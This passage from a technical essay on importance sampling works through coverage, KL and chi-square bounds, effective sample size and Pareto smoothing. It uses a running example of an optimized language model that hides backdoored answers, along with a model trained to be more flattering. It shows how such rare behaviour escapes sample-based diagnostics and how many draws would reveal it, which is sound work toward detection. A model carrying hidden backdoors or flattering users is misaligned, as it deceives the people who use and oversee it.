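The bound can be proved using the quantity log ρ − 1 + 1/ρ, which is never negative. Its average under ν is at most D(ν‖μ), because 1/ρ averages at most 1 under ν. Wherever ρ ≥ M, the quantity is at least log M − 1, so the bound follows from Markov's inequality. For small divergences, it is much sharper than the similar bound (L + 1)/log M from Beh and colleagues. At M = 10⁷ with L = 0.151, the older bound is 0.071 and the new one is 0.0100, which matches the true coverage in the backdoor example to three decimal places.

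Guaranteeing a coverage of at most ε from the KL divergence alone therefore requires M = e · exp(D/ε). Because D is divided by the tolerated share ε, even a small divergence can require a very large M. With D = 0.151 nats and ε = 0.01, the exponent is 15.1, and exp(15.1) is several million.

### What an accurate total costs

Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, use coverage to determine how many samples are needed. They assume one can compute only τ = Zρ, where Z is an unknown constant. Since ρ averages 1 under μ, the average of τ under μ is Z, which physicists call the partition function. Estimating Z to within a factor of 1 ± ε is equivalent to getting the sample average of ρ within ε of 1, so this is again the problem of the constant function f = 1.

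The answer depends on the integrated coverage,

ICov_M(ν‖μ) = ∫₀^M Cov_t(ν‖μ) dt,

which equals the ν-average of the weight after capping it at M. As M grows, it rises towards the uncapped average, 1 + χ². (Block and Shetty give χ² as the ceiling, which cannot be right when ν = μ, but the difference does not affect their rates.)

Leaving out constant factors, their rule is to find an M for which ICov_M/M ≤ ε and then take M/ε draws. To see why this works, we can split the average weight into contributions from weights above M and weights up to M. The contribution from weights above M has expected value at most Cov_M, which is at most ICov_M/M and so at most ε. For weights up to M, the μ-average of ρ² is at most ICov_M, so the variance of their contribution is at most ICov_M/n ≤ εM/n, which equals ε² when n = M/ε. Both errors are then of order ε. Chatterjee and Diaconis split the weights similarly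 but bounded the average of ρ² by the cutoff itself, which is usually much larger than ICov_M.

In the backdoor example, the ratio falls quickly at first and then gets stuck:

| M | Cov_M | ICov_M | ICov_M/M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 0.010 |
| 10⁷ | 0.01 | 100,001 | 0.010 |
| 10⁸ | 0 | 100,001 | 0.001 |

For ε = 0.02, an M of about 100 is enough, and the rule gives about 5,000 draws. For ε = 0.005, M has to be 2 × 10⁷, and the rule gives 4 billion draws. The first figure is higher than necessary because the rule has to work for every pair of distributions with the same integrated coverage, but the second is about right.

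Block and Shetty prove that no estimator can do better in general, using examples like this one. They compare ν = μ with a ν whose weight is 1 − ε almost everywhere and very large on a set of base probability p. Until a draw falls in that set, every observed τ has the same value, so the two cases are indistinguishable. But Z differs between them by a factor of 1 − ε, so estimating it accurately requires distinguishing them, which takes on the order of 1/p draws. Their printed proof of the integrated-coverage bound gives the coverage of the rare set as p, but by their definition it is about ε. With the correct value, the construction still gives the bound up to a constant factor, provided p is at most ε².

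The same paper translates these results into familiar divergences. If the only thing known is a bound on the KL divergence, the number of draws needed for accuracy ε can be of the order of

exp(c · D/ε)/ε

for some constant c. If the chi-square divergence is known to be bounded, about χ²/ε² draws are enough.

The backdoor example attains the first rate. Let h be the share of ν in A, here 0.01. Solving the formula for D gives a weight on A of about e · exp(D/h), and the base probability of A is h divided by this weight. The average wait for an answer from A is therefore

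1/μ(A) ≈ e · exp(D/h)/h = 2.7 × 3.7 million × 100 ≈ 10⁹.

This is the KL rate with ε = h and c = 1. The chi-square rate gives the same figure, since χ² is 10⁵ and 10⁵/0.01² = 10⁹. χ² itself would be too small a sample size, because 100,000 draws have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a backdoored answer.

The KL and chi-square bounds behave very differently as the tolerance shrinks. With a KL divergence of 0.151, 0.1% of ν's probability can lie on outcomes whose total base probability is about 10⁻⁶⁹. With a chi-square divergence of 10⁵, outcomes that hold 0.1% of ν's probability must have a total base probability of at least about 10⁻¹¹. Limiting the chi-square divergence therefore gives some protection against rare behavior, but limiting the KL divergence gives almost none.

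For KL, the bounds that Block and Shetty describe as tight match only in form. Both are exponential in D/ε, but the constant multiplying D/ε is 6 in the upper bound and ½ in the lower bound. When D/ε = 15, exp(6 × 15) is about 10³⁹ and exp(15/2) is about 1,800, so the theorem can't be used to plan a sample size.

### Producing a sample is cheaper than estimating the total

One may want to produce a single answer that looks as if it came from ν, rather than estimate an average under ν. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) asked how many base draws one needs to pick one whose distribution is within ε of ν in total variation (TV). This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Flamich and Wells (2024) explain why it suits this purpose in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity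 of Approximate Channel Simulation*. If an observer sees one sample and must guess which of two equally likely distributions produced it, the best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½TV.

Rejection sampling, the classical method, accepts each draw X with probability ρ(X)/M and returns an accepted draw. If no weight exceeds M, accepted draws follow ν exactly, and on average one draw in M is accepted. Block and Polyanskiy drop the part of ν with weights above M, which introduces an error equal to the share dropped. They find that, up to logarithmic factors, about exp(D/ε) draws suffice given a bound on the KL divergence, and χ²/ε given a bound on the chi-square divergence. They also prove nearly matching worst-case lower bounds.

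Rejection sampling needs the exact ratio ρ. Flamich and Wells avoid this requirement with a method that gives the draws increasing random waiting times, divides each time by the draw's weight and returns the draw with the smallest result. An unknown constant factor in the weights rescales all the results equally, so it does not change which draw is returned. They prove that exp₂((D + c)/ε) draws suffice, with D in bits and c about 1.5. When D is small, c dominates the exponent and makes the bound very loose. Block and Shetty sharpen the analysis by using coverage, showing that about M log(1/ε) draws are enough if Cov_M is a modest fraction of ε.

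In the backdoor example, sampling takes far fewer draws than estimation. An ordinary base answer is already within 0.01 of ν, so an observer trying to tell the two apart would guess right at most 50.5% of the time. Halving this distance by rejection sampling takes about 7 million draws, while estimating Z to within half a percent takes about 4 billion.

A few million draws can help a sampler even when A turns up once in a billion, because the sampler has to be right only on average over many runs. Take 50 million draws with M = 10⁷. In 95% of such samples there is no backdoored answer. But an ordinary answer passes the test only about once in 10 million draws, while a backdoored one always passes, so the first answer accepted is backdoored 1% of the time. Over many runs, the sampler therefore returns backdoored answers at almost exactly the right rate. An estimate of that rate has to be right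 in a single run, but it is usually zero, and with one backdoored answer in the sample it is 0.2, or 20 times too high.

In Block and Shetty's analysis, sampling depends on the coverage at one value of M, while estimation depends on the coverage at all values up to M. If the weights are bounded, the number of draws needed is proportional to log(1/ε) for sampling but still to 1/ε² for estimation, as in ordinary averaging.

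Flamich and Wells cite a proof that, for a broad class of methods, exact sampling requires on average at least as many draws as the largest weight. In the toy language model, the largest weight is 5 × 10²⁰ because of one answer that is too improbable to ever appear in practice. Approximate sampling needs only around ten thousand base answers to get within about two percentage points of the optimized distribution.

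### Other divergences, and the direction that matters

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* compares the lower limits that several divergences place on the number of draws. An f-divergence is the μ-average of f(ρ) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. The earlier argument that n weighted draws can represent a KL divergence of at most log n extends to every f-divergence, where the maximum is [f(n) + (n − 1)f(0)]/n. The paper proves that if the true divergence is well above this maximum, then with probability at least ½, either the average weight is too high or the sample misjudges the average of f(ρ) by more than the allowed error.

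The maxima for KL and chi-square grow without limit as n increases. The maximum is 1 − 1/n for total variation and 2(1 − 1/√n) for the squared Hellinger distance, the μ-average of (√ρ − 1)². Because both distances are bounded, the number of draws calculated from either one is never large. With both error tolerances at 0.1, the number calculated from total variation is at most seven, even if the two distributions have no outcome in common.

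These conditions are necessary, but all are far too weak in the backdoor example. The chi-square condition requires about 100,000 draws, and the other three require about one. The total variation distance is 0.01 whether the base probability of A is 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁹⁰ or zero. Block and Shetty prove that a bound on a divergence of this kind can't guarantee an accurate estimate from any finite number of draws.

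The paper on necessary sample size also tests its conditions on normal distributions. When the proposal has mean 0, the target has mean 3 and both have variance 1, the KL condition requires about 50 draws, total variation about 4 and Hellinger about 6. For chi-square, the paper reports about 10³, based on a simulation with 10⁸ samples. The exact formula, χ² = e⁹ − 1, leads to about 6,700 draws. For a target mean of 3.5, it leads to about 170,000, compared with the paper's 10⁴. Most of the average of ρ² comes from values around twice the target mean, which the proposal produces about once in a billion draws or less. If the simulation drew from the proposal, it probably missed these values, so a sampled estimate of the chi-square divergence can be too low for the same reason that importance sampling fails.

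When two distributions differ in variance, it matters which one is the proposal. If the proposal has variance 1 and the target has variance 4, the target's tails are heavier, the weights are unbounded and χ² is infinite. With the roles reversed, no weight exceeds 2 and χ² is only 0.51. Total variation and Hellinger distance are the same in both cases because they are symmetric. The KL divergence D(ν‖μ) is finite in both, at 0.81 and 0.32, so it still gives a usable figure when χ² does not.

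As in the four-answer example, the reverse divergence D(μ‖ν) gives almost no weight to outputs that are rare under μ. For the backdoor, it stays at 0.01005 nats even as the base probability of A falls to zero and D(ν‖μ) goes to infinity. The reverse divergence can also greatly overstate the number of samples needed when ν lacks some of μ's behavior. If training removes half of the base model's answers and doubles the probability of the rest, D(μ‖ν) is infinite because ν never gives the removed answers. But every weight is 0 or 2, so reweighting takes few samples.

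### Error as distance moved

Coste and Goldman (2026), in *The Wasserstein Cost of Importance Sampling*, find an error that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the space. Their formula contains no exponential of a divergence, so at first it looks incompatible with the results above.

They measure error by the Wasserstein or transport distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. They compare ν with the whole set of reweighted draws, and their theorem covers distributions on a d-dimensional cube with d ≥ 3. As n grows, the expected p-th power of the distance (where p ≥ 1 sets how heavily long moves count) is of order

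n^(−p/d) · ∫ ν(x) μ(x)^(−p/d) dx,

where ν(x) and μ(x) are the two densities.

The rate is slow mainly because it takes many points to fill a high-dimensional space. It is the same when ν = μ, where no reweighting is needed. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many draws. In return, a small distance with p = 1 guarantees accurate averages for all slowly changing functions at once, while Theorem 1.1 covers one function at a time.

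The mismatch between μ and ν affects only the constant in front, and only weakly. With p = 1 in ten dimensions, a region where the base density is 10⁷ times lower counts about five times as much. The best proposal is therefore flatter than the target. In three dimensions with squared distances, it is proportional to ν(x)^(3/5), which puts more points in sparse regions than ν does.

Coste and Goldman assume that both densities have positive lower and finite upper bounds, so the weights can't be arbitrarily large. They name this as the main limitation of their work. Their rate also describes the limit of very large n, after the draws have reached every important region, while the KL result describes how many draws are needed to reach those regions. Transport distance would also be a poor way to detect the backdoor, since leaving out 1% of the probability adds at most 1% of the width of the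 space to the error. Applying it to text would first require defining a distance between answers.

### Choosing a quantity

The right measure depends on what the draws are for. The backdoor example gives very different figures for tasks that sound alike:

| Task | Relevant quantity | Base draws in the backdoor example |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a function between 0 and 1, to within 0.05 | Coverage, with a tolerated share below 0.05 | A few hundred |
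| One answer within 0.005 of ν in total variation | Coverage at a single M | 7 million |
| A first look at a backdoored answer | μ(A) | 1 billion |
| Normalizing constant to within 0.5% | Integrated coverage | 4 billion |
| Backdoor rate to within a tenth of its value | Integrated coverage of ν restricted to A | 100 billion |

For the last row, Block and Shetty apply their rule to the target reweighted by the function of interest, as Chatterjee and Diaconis did for rare events. This restricts the target to A, where every answer then has a weight of 10⁹. A typical error of 10% requires about 100 samples that land in A.

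The KL divergence is a good guide to the number of samples needed when the log weight is a sum of many comparable terms, or when only the order of magnitude of a very large exponent is needed. It can also overstate that number. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, with the training data distribution as ν and the trained model as μ. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, which would suggest that the number of samples needed grows exponentially, but the coverage did not get worse.

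In the same task, the KL divergence kept improving during training while the coverage sometimes deteriorated. Chen and colleagues then tested how well each measure predicted the chance that at least one of N attempts solves a problem. The two did about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N. The experiment shows that the two measures can disagree in a trained model without anyone constructing a hidden set by hand. Because it used a single synthetic task, it does not show how often they disagree in large language models.

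## Effective sample size as an estimate of the chi-square divergence

Coverage and the KL divergence are properties of the two distributions, and a set of base draws does not come with either of them. Most users of importance sampling therefore watch a number that they can compute from their own weights, the effective sample size (ESS). For n draws with weights w₁, …, wₙ,

ESS = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

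If k of the weights are equal and the rest are zero, the ESS is k. Its maximum is n, when all the weights are equal, and its minimum is 1, when a single draw has all the weight. Multiplying every weight by the same constant doesn't change the ESS, so we only need to know ρ up to a constant.

### From the weights to the divergence

Dividing by n turns the sums into averages:

ESS/n = [ (1/n) Σ wᵢ ]² / [ (1/n) Σ wᵢ² ].

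As n grows, the average weight tends to 1 and the average squared weight tends to the μ-average of ρ², which is 1 + χ². Hence

ESS/n → 1/(1 + χ²(ν‖μ)).

The quantity n/ESS − 1 estimates χ². It equals the variance of the sampled weights after rescaling them to average 1.

In the four-answer example from the beginning, where training makes a model more flattering, 1 + χ² is 5.65, so a hundred base answers should be worth about 18 answers from the trained model. A sample with the expected 60 direct answers, 30 hedged, 9 joking and 1 flattering has an ESS of 17.7.

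The same quantity gives a sample size that is sufficient for any bounded f. Agapiou and colleagues prove that if |f| never exceeds 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalized estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/n and its bias is at most 12(1 + χ²)/n. Sanz-Alonso and Wang quote the bias bound with a 4 in place of the 12, but it still shrinks as 1/n. If f lies between 0 and 1, as when we estimate how often a model does something, the errors halve, so the bound on the mean squared error falls by a factor of four to (1 + χ²)/n. For large n this is about 1/ESS, so an ESS of 400 keeps the typical error of any such estimate to at most about 0.05.

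Whether a sample of this size is also necessary depends on where ν puts its probability. Sanz-Alonso and Wang adapt the lower half of Chatterjee and Diaconis's argument by placing the cut at α(1 + χ²), for some α below 1. With probability at least 1 − n/(α(1 + χ²)), no sampled weight exceeds the cut. The sample then misses the whole region where ρ is above the cut, which is a serious loss only if ν puts a substantial share of its probability there. They show that it does when the variance of ρ over draws from ν is smaller than (1 + χ²)². This condition holds, for example, when the measurement noise shrinks in a Bayesian problem of fixed dimension.

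They note that the condition can fail in high dimensions. It fails badly for the 100 tosses of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads, where the variance is about 13,600 times too large to meet it. Only about 5% of ν has a weight above 1 + χ², which is 2.8 million. When log weights are sums of many terms, as they are for long texts, a sample much smaller than χ² can still cover nearly all of the target.

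### How the effective sample size relates to the KL divergence

By Jensen's inequality, 1 + χ² is at least exp(D(ν‖μ)), so the limit of ESS/n is at most exp(−D). If the limit is one half, the KL divergence is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats. A low limit does not imply a large KL divergence, because a small set of outputs with huge weights can make χ² enormous while adding little to D, as the hidden backdoor did.

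When the log weights are normally distributed, the two divergences determine each other. Suppose that log ρ(X), for draws X from μ, is normal with mean m and variance s². The average of the exponential of a normal variable is exp(mean + variance/2). Since ρ must average 1, m has to be −s²/2. Then 2 log ρ has mean −s² and variance 4s², so

1 + χ² = exp(−s² + 2s²) = exp(s²).

Reweighting a normal distribution by ρ moves its mean up by s² and leaves its variance alone. Under ν, log ρ therefore has mean s²/2, which is D. It follows that

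1 + χ² = exp(2D), and ESS/n → exp(−2D).

The ESS falls to half of n when D = (log 2)/2, or about 0.35 nats. The formula is exact, for example, for two normal distributions with the same covariance and different means, which follows from the general formula for Gaussians in Sanz-Alonso and Wang.

The formula also shows how hard χ² is to measure. Estimating the average of ρ² from base draws is itself importance sampling, with a target distribution proportional to μρ². This target shifts the mean of log ρ from its value under μ by twice as many standard deviations as ν does, so its KL divergence from μ is 4D. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, an accurate estimate needs on the order of exp(4D) draws, compared with exp(D) for ordinary averages.

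| D (nats) | Limit of ESS/n | Base draws worth 100 direct draws | Base draws to measure χ², roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 200 | 4 |
| 1.15 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2.3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4.6 | 0.0001 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 6.9 | 0.000001 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

The last column gives only the order of magnitude, and for small D it is too low in practice, but the important part is how fast it grows. The toy language model with 500 two-way token choices has D = 2.5, and its 1 + χ² is 145, close to exp(2D), or about 150. The ESS of 1,000 base answers should therefore be 7. But a typical sample of this size gives an ESS of around 30, because the answers that contribute most to the average of ρ² are too rare to appear in it.

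When log weights are sums, the normal approximation is best near the middle of the distribution, but χ² depends on the far tail. In the coin example, exp(2D) is 14 million, five times the true 1 + χ². Results with about 84 heads contribute most to the average of ρ², and a fair coin gives 84 or more heads about once in a trillion samples.

The approximation can also fail completely. When the proposal and target are normal with the same mean and the target has c times the proposal's variance, Sanz-Alonso and Wang's formula gives 1 + χ² = 1/√(c(2 − c)), which grows without bound as c approaches 2. At c = 2, D is only 0.15 nats, so the rule exp(−2D) would predict an ESS of 0.74n.

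When χ² is infinite, ESS/n falls toward zero as the number of draws n grows. Agapiou and colleagues describe the case of weights w whose density falls off as w^−(a + 1), with a between 1 and 2. The average of n/ESS then grows like n^(2−a). With a = 4/3, taking a thousand times as many draws multiplies this average by about a hundred, so the resulting estimate of χ² mainly reflects the number of draws.

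### What Kong's approximation leaves out

The name "effective sample size" comes from a comparison with direct sampling. In a 1992 technical report, Augustine Kong defined it as n times the variance of a simple average of f over n draws from ν, divided by the variance of the self-normalized estimate Jₙ(f) from n draws from μ. By this definition, an ESS of 18 means that the weighted sample estimates the average of f as precisely as 18 direct draws from ν would.

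This quantity depends on f, unlike the formula, which uses only the weights. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, reconstruct the steps between the two. They estimate that thousands of publications use the formula, but found none that derives it in full.

Kong first ignores the bias of Jₙ(f), which is harmless in large samples. He then approximates the ratio in Jₙ(f) by a linear function of its numerator and denominator, which gives

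Var Jₙ(f) ≈ (1/n) Σ ν(x) ρ(x) (f(x) − I(f))².

The decisive step replaces this average of a product by the product of two averages. The average of ρ over ν is 1 + χ², and the average of (f − I(f))² is the variance of f under ν, so

Var Jₙ(f) ≈ (1/n) (1 + χ²) Var_ν(f).

A direct average has variance Var_ν(f)/n. Dividing the importance sampling variance by this cancels the factors involving f and leaves an ESS of n/(1 + χ²). Replacing the averages of ρ and ρ² with their sample versions then gives the usual formula.

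The step drops the covariance, under ν, between an output's weight and its squared deviation (f − I(f))². Kong and two coauthors acknowledged in 1994 that this covariance might not be small, but saw an advantage in the result no longer depending on f.

The four-answer example shows how much the remainder can matter. The formula gives an ESS of 17.7 per 100 base answers for both the rate of flattery and the rate of hedging. The linearized variance gives a true ESS of about 6 for flattery, because the heavily weighted answer is also the flattering one, and 33 for hedging.

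Elvira and colleagues compared the formula with the true ESS for estimating the mean of a standard normal target. When they moved the proposal's mean away from zero, the formula was always too high, and the gap grew with the shift. For large samples, the linearized variance implies that the formula is too high by a factor of 1 + m² for a shift of m, so it gives twice the true value when the shift is one standard deviation. When they widened the proposal instead, the formula became too low in large samples. With a proposal of standard deviation 2, it gives 0.66n, while the true value is about 1.16n. The wide proposal is better than direct sampling here because it produces more of the extreme values that largely determine the error of the mean. Elvira and colleagues use this result to reject the common belief that a low ESS always means importance sampling is failing.

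They also give an example in which μ and ν are the same distribution. Every weight is then 1 and the ESS is n, which is correct by Kong's definition. But suppose we want to estimate the probability that a standard normal variable lies more than 4 units from zero, which is about 6 in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain no such value. An ESS of 1,000 means only that the sample is as good as 1,000 direct draws from the target, which are also far too few to estimate this probability.

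As a partial remedy, Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by |f(x)| before computing the ESS. For the rate of flattery, this gives all flattering answers the same weight and all other answers zero weight, so the new ESS is the number of flattering answers in the sample. With 100 base answers, it is 1 on average, which describes the evidence much better than 17.7 does.

The absence of f from the formula does not matter when the aim is to compare two models, because n/ESS − 1 converges to χ² whenever χ² is finite, regardless of the function being averaged. The difficulty with using the formula for this comparison is that it includes only the outputs that were sampled.

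### Healthy readings from failed samples

In the four-answer example, a sample of 100 base answers has an ESS of about 76 if it contains no flattering answer and 17.7 if it contains one. The sample without a flattering answer misses the main difference between the two models, so it makes them look closer together.

Resampling can make the ESS even more misleading. Sequential methods often draw a new set from the weighted sample, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and then give every member of the new set equal weight. Elvira and colleagues point out that the ESS is then always n, even if the new set consists of n copies of one output.

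Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general result about a closely related diagnostic, the variance of the plain estimate as computed from the sample:

vₙ(f) = (1/n²) Σ f(Xᵢ)² ρ(Xᵢ)² − Iₙ(f)²/n.

A common practice is to keep sampling until vₙ(f) falls below some tolerance ε. Their Theorem 2.1 concerns any μ, any ν and any f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1. At some sample size no larger than

ε⁻² · 2^(1 + 1/ε³),

vₙ(f) is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The bound depends only on ε, while the sample size that importance sampling really needs can be as large as one likes. For a sufficiently hard problem, the rule is therefore likely to announce success far too early.

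The proof looks for a range of weights that the sample is likely to miss. The average weight under μ is 1, and it is also the integral of μ(ρ ≥ t) over all t > 0. Divide the values of t from 1 upwards into ranges that each run from one power of 2 to the next. Among the first 1/ε³ or so of these, at least one must contribute less than ε³ to the integral. If t is a suitable point in that range and n is about t/ε², the chance that any of the n weights exceeds ε²n is at most 3ε. When none does,

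(1/n²) Σ f(Xᵢ)² ρ(Xᵢ)² ≤ ε² · (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ)² ρ(Xᵢ).

The average on the right has expected value ‖f‖², which is at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds 1/ε with probability at most ε. If neither of the two unlikely events occurs, vₙ(f) is below ε. In the theorem as printed, n is chosen before the distributions, but in the proof it depends on them. Only the upper bound on n is the same for every problem.

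That bound is far too large to be of direct practical use. For ε = 0.1 it is 2.14 × 10³⁰³ draws, and the guaranteed probability is only 0.6. Chatterjee and Diaconis do not know whether they could reduce it to a realistic size, and they present the theorem as a conceptual objection to the rule.

Their practical evidence comes from the coin example with f = 1, where the correct answer is known to be 1. They plotted the estimated standard deviation √vₙ and the actual error for up to a million draws. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, but the actual error was often much larger.

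To see why, suppose that an ordinary sample of 1,000 draws from the fair coin includes one result with 65 heads, two with 64, three with 63, none higher, and the rest in about their expected numbers. The average weight is then 0.18 and √vₙ is about 0.07, so the answer would appear to be 0.18 ± 0.07. The true standard deviation of the estimate is about 53, because rare samples contain gigantic weights. In a sample without them, nearly all the weights are close to zero and hardly vary.

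Chatterjee and Diaconis say that practitioners usually prefer self-normalized versions of vₙ, which may have the same flaw, but that they have no proof. The ESS is essentially such a version. For f = 1,

vₙ(1) = Iₙ(1)² · (1/ESS − 1/n),

so the ESS is what remains of vₙ after dividing by the square of the average weight. In the sample just described this is a clear improvement. The ESS is about 7 out of 1,000, which would worry any careful user, although the limiting formula n/(1 + χ²) gives 0.0004. Dividing by the average weight cancels the effect that made vₙ so small.

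The improvement depends on the sample containing a range of weights, with a few far above the rest. If all the sampled weights are equal, the ESS is n, no matter what the sample has missed. So the ESS can fail on particular pairs of distributions, but a counterpart to Theorem 2.1 that would apply to every pair is missing.

Estimating the KL divergence from the same base draws has the same problem. Chatterjee and Diaconis expect any diagnostic that is itself an importance-sampling estimate to be unreliable, because it fails when the estimate it is supposed to check fails.

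### The share of the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different test. Let Qₙ be the largest weight in the sample divided by the sum of all the weights, and let qₙ be the expected value of Qₙ over samples of size n. They suggest accepting n as large enough once qₙ is below a threshold such as 0.01. Because Qₙ lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over repeated samples estimates qₙ well. Repeated sampling can take a lot of computation when n is large, but, like the ESS, the test does not require the normalizing constant.

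The two diagnostics are closely connected. The sum of the squared normalized weights is at least Qₙ² and at most Qₙ, so

1/Qₙ ≤ ESS ≤ 1/Qₙ².

When the largest weight is 1% of the total, the ESS is between 100 and 10,000. In the sample of 1,000 coin results above, the one result with 65 heads has 30% of the total weight, 30 times the 1% threshold.

The test should work when log ρ(Y) stays close to its average L under ν. Suppose n is well below e^L. The largest of n weights is typically near the value a for which nμ(ρ ≥ a) = 1. By the importance-sampling identity, the weights up to a have an expected sum of nν(ρ ≤ a). Since a is far below e^L, the event ρ ≤ a is very unlikely under ν, and most of its probability comes from weights just below a. In n draws from the base distribution, only a few weights fall in that range, so the sum is only a few times a. The largest weight therefore makes up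 a substantial share of the sum until n approaches e^L.

Chatterjee and Diaconis make this rigorous for large Gibbs measures, the energy-based distributions of statistical physics, provided there is no first-order phase transition between the two temperatures. They show that qₙ becomes exponentially small if n grows fast enough with the size of the system for importance sampling to work, but not if n grows too slowly.

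Agapiou and colleagues report a more extreme outcome in a simpler setting, where the coordinates are independent and all play a similar role. Unless n grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, the largest share and the ESS both tend to 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove, for any μ and ν, that qₙ must become small if importance sampling works. If εₙ is the average error of Iₙ(1), then

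qₙ ≤ C · max{ 1/n, log log(1/εₙ) / log(1/εₙ) }

for some universal constant C. The bound decreases so slowly that it has no practical use, as they acknowledge. For an average error of 1% it gives only 0.33C, and they do not calculate C.

In the coin example, they estimated qₙ from 500 repetitions at each sample size. The estimate was stable and correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They also applied the test to Knuth's path-counting problem, using 31 simulated runs. The value of qₙ was above 0.2 for 1,000 paths, began to fall appreciably around 10,000, and was tiny by 100,000. This suggests that a manageable sample size was enough for Knuth's estimate.

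Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simple counterexample to the test. Let μ be uniform on N points. Let ν give probability 1/(2N) to each of the first N − 1 points and the remaining (N + 1)/(2N), just over half, to the last one. The weight is ½ everywhere except at the last point, where it is (N + 1)/2.

With N equal to one million, 99.9% of samples of 1,000 draws miss the last point. All the weights in such a sample are equal, so Qₙ is 0.001 and the ESS is 1,000. The rare samples that include the last point raise qₙ only to about 0.002, which is still well under the threshold, although the typical sample misses half of the target. The true 1 + χ² is about 250,000. The KL divergence is also misleading here, since e^L is only about 500, fewer than the 1,000 draws.

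For language models, this would correspond to a base model that gives some answer once in a million attempts and an optimized model that gives it half the time. As with the hidden backdoor, we could detect the problem only from exact weights, which would average 0.5 instead of 1.

Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler divergence into adaptive importance sampling schemes*, use the largest share more cautiously. They study normal proposals fitted to an event in high dimension, and call a proposal efficient if the expected largest share and the average relative error of the estimated probability both go to zero however slowly n grows. The second condition keeps them from relying on the weights alone. They can prove that this condition holds because they know the distributions, but a user with only a list of weights could not.

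### The ceiling on what base draws can report

Even when the weights vary, the number of draws limits how large a divergence the ESS can indicate. The ESS is at least 1, so n/ESS is at most n, and the estimate of log(1 + χ²) from n base draws can't exceed log n. This limit is 4.6 nats for 100 draws, 6.9 for 1,000 and 13.8 for a million. Raising it by one nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws. If the log weights are normal, the KL divergence D is half of log(1 + χ²), so 1,000 draws can't indicate a D above about 3.5 nats.

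In the coin example, the true log(1 + χ²) is 14.8, which is higher than the estimate can go even with a million draws. The estimate reaches its ceiling only when one draw holds all the weight, so it is usually somewhat lower. The sample of 1,000 coin results, with an ESS of about 7, gives an estimate of 4.9.

Close to the ceiling, the estimate is about the same for large and enormous distances. If the toy language model's answers are 5,000 tokens long, log(1 + χ²) is 50 nats, and at 50,000 tokens it is about 500. With 1,000 base answers, the estimate would typically be between 6 and 6.9 in both cases. An ESS near 1 therefore shows that the base draws are inadequate, but not by how much.

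This ceiling applies only to draws from the base model. Since 1 + χ² is also the ν-average of ρ, averaging the weights of optimized answers estimates it too, and those weights have no upper limit. With normal log weights, this takes on the order of exp(D) optimized answers, compared with exp(4D) base answers. In the coin example, these numbers are a few hundred and about 200 billion. For the 5,000-token answers, where D is 25 nats, even exp(D) is about 75 billion. However, averaging log ρ over a hundred optimized answers would still estimate D to within about 1 nat.

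## Pareto smoothing and the tail-shape diagnostic

The effective sample size depends only on the weights in the sample, but the pattern of the largest ones suggests how large the weights not yet drawn might be. A weight of 300 is unlikely to appear soon if the largest so far are 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 and 2.8, but it may well appear soon if they are 80, 35, 20 and 14.

Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS) fits a curve to this pattern. It replaces the largest weights with steadier values taken from the curve, and it reports the curve's shape, k-hat, as a warning. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2017) describes the method and tests it in simulations. A revised version with the same title (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) adds a theory of the error and changes the warning threshold.

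### The generalized Pareto tail

Take only the weights above some high threshold u. The generalized Pareto distribution gives the share of these that also exceed a higher value y as

P(ρ > y | ρ > u) = [1 + k(y − u)/σ]^(−1/k).

The scale σ is positive, and the shape k can have either sign. If k is negative, the share reaches zero at u + σ/|k|, so the weights have an upper limit. If k is zero, the formula becomes the exponential exp(−(y − u)/σ). If k is positive, the share falls off like y^(−1/k), and a larger k means a heavier tail.

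Pareto smoothing uses this family because, for most textbook distributions, the tail above u approaches a generalized Pareto distribution as u rises. Pickands, and independently Balkema and de Haan, proved this in the 1970s.

The shape k determines which moments of the weights are finite. When k is positive, the average of ρ^a is finite for a below 1/k and infinite for a above it. The variance of the weights is therefore finite for k below ½ and infinite for k above it. The mean would be infinite for k above 1, but importance weights average 1, so the true k is at most 1. An estimate of k can still be higher.

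In *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues express the same fact using Rényi divergences, a family in which order 1 is the KL divergence and order 2 is log(1 + χ²). The divergence of order a is finite when a is below 1/k and infinite when a is above it. So when k is between ½ and 1, the chi-square divergence is infinite but the KL divergence is finite.

The shape k also determines how quickly coverage falls. If the base probability of a weight above t falls like t^(−1/k), the share of ν on outputs with weights above t falls like t^(−(1−k)/k). To make this share ten times smaller, t has to grow by a factor of 10 when k = 0.5, 215 when k = 0.7 and a billion when k = 0.9.

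### Infinite variance at less than one nat

Let the base distribution μ be exponential with rate 1 and the optimized distribution ν exponential with rate 1/θ, where θ > 1. Outputs under ν are then θ times as large on average. The weight is

ρ(x) = (1/θ) · exp((1 − 1/θ)x).

Under μ, the chance that x exceeds c is e^(−c). Solving ρ(x) > t for x gives

μ(ρ > t) = (θt)^(−θ/(θ−1)) for t ≥ 1/θ.

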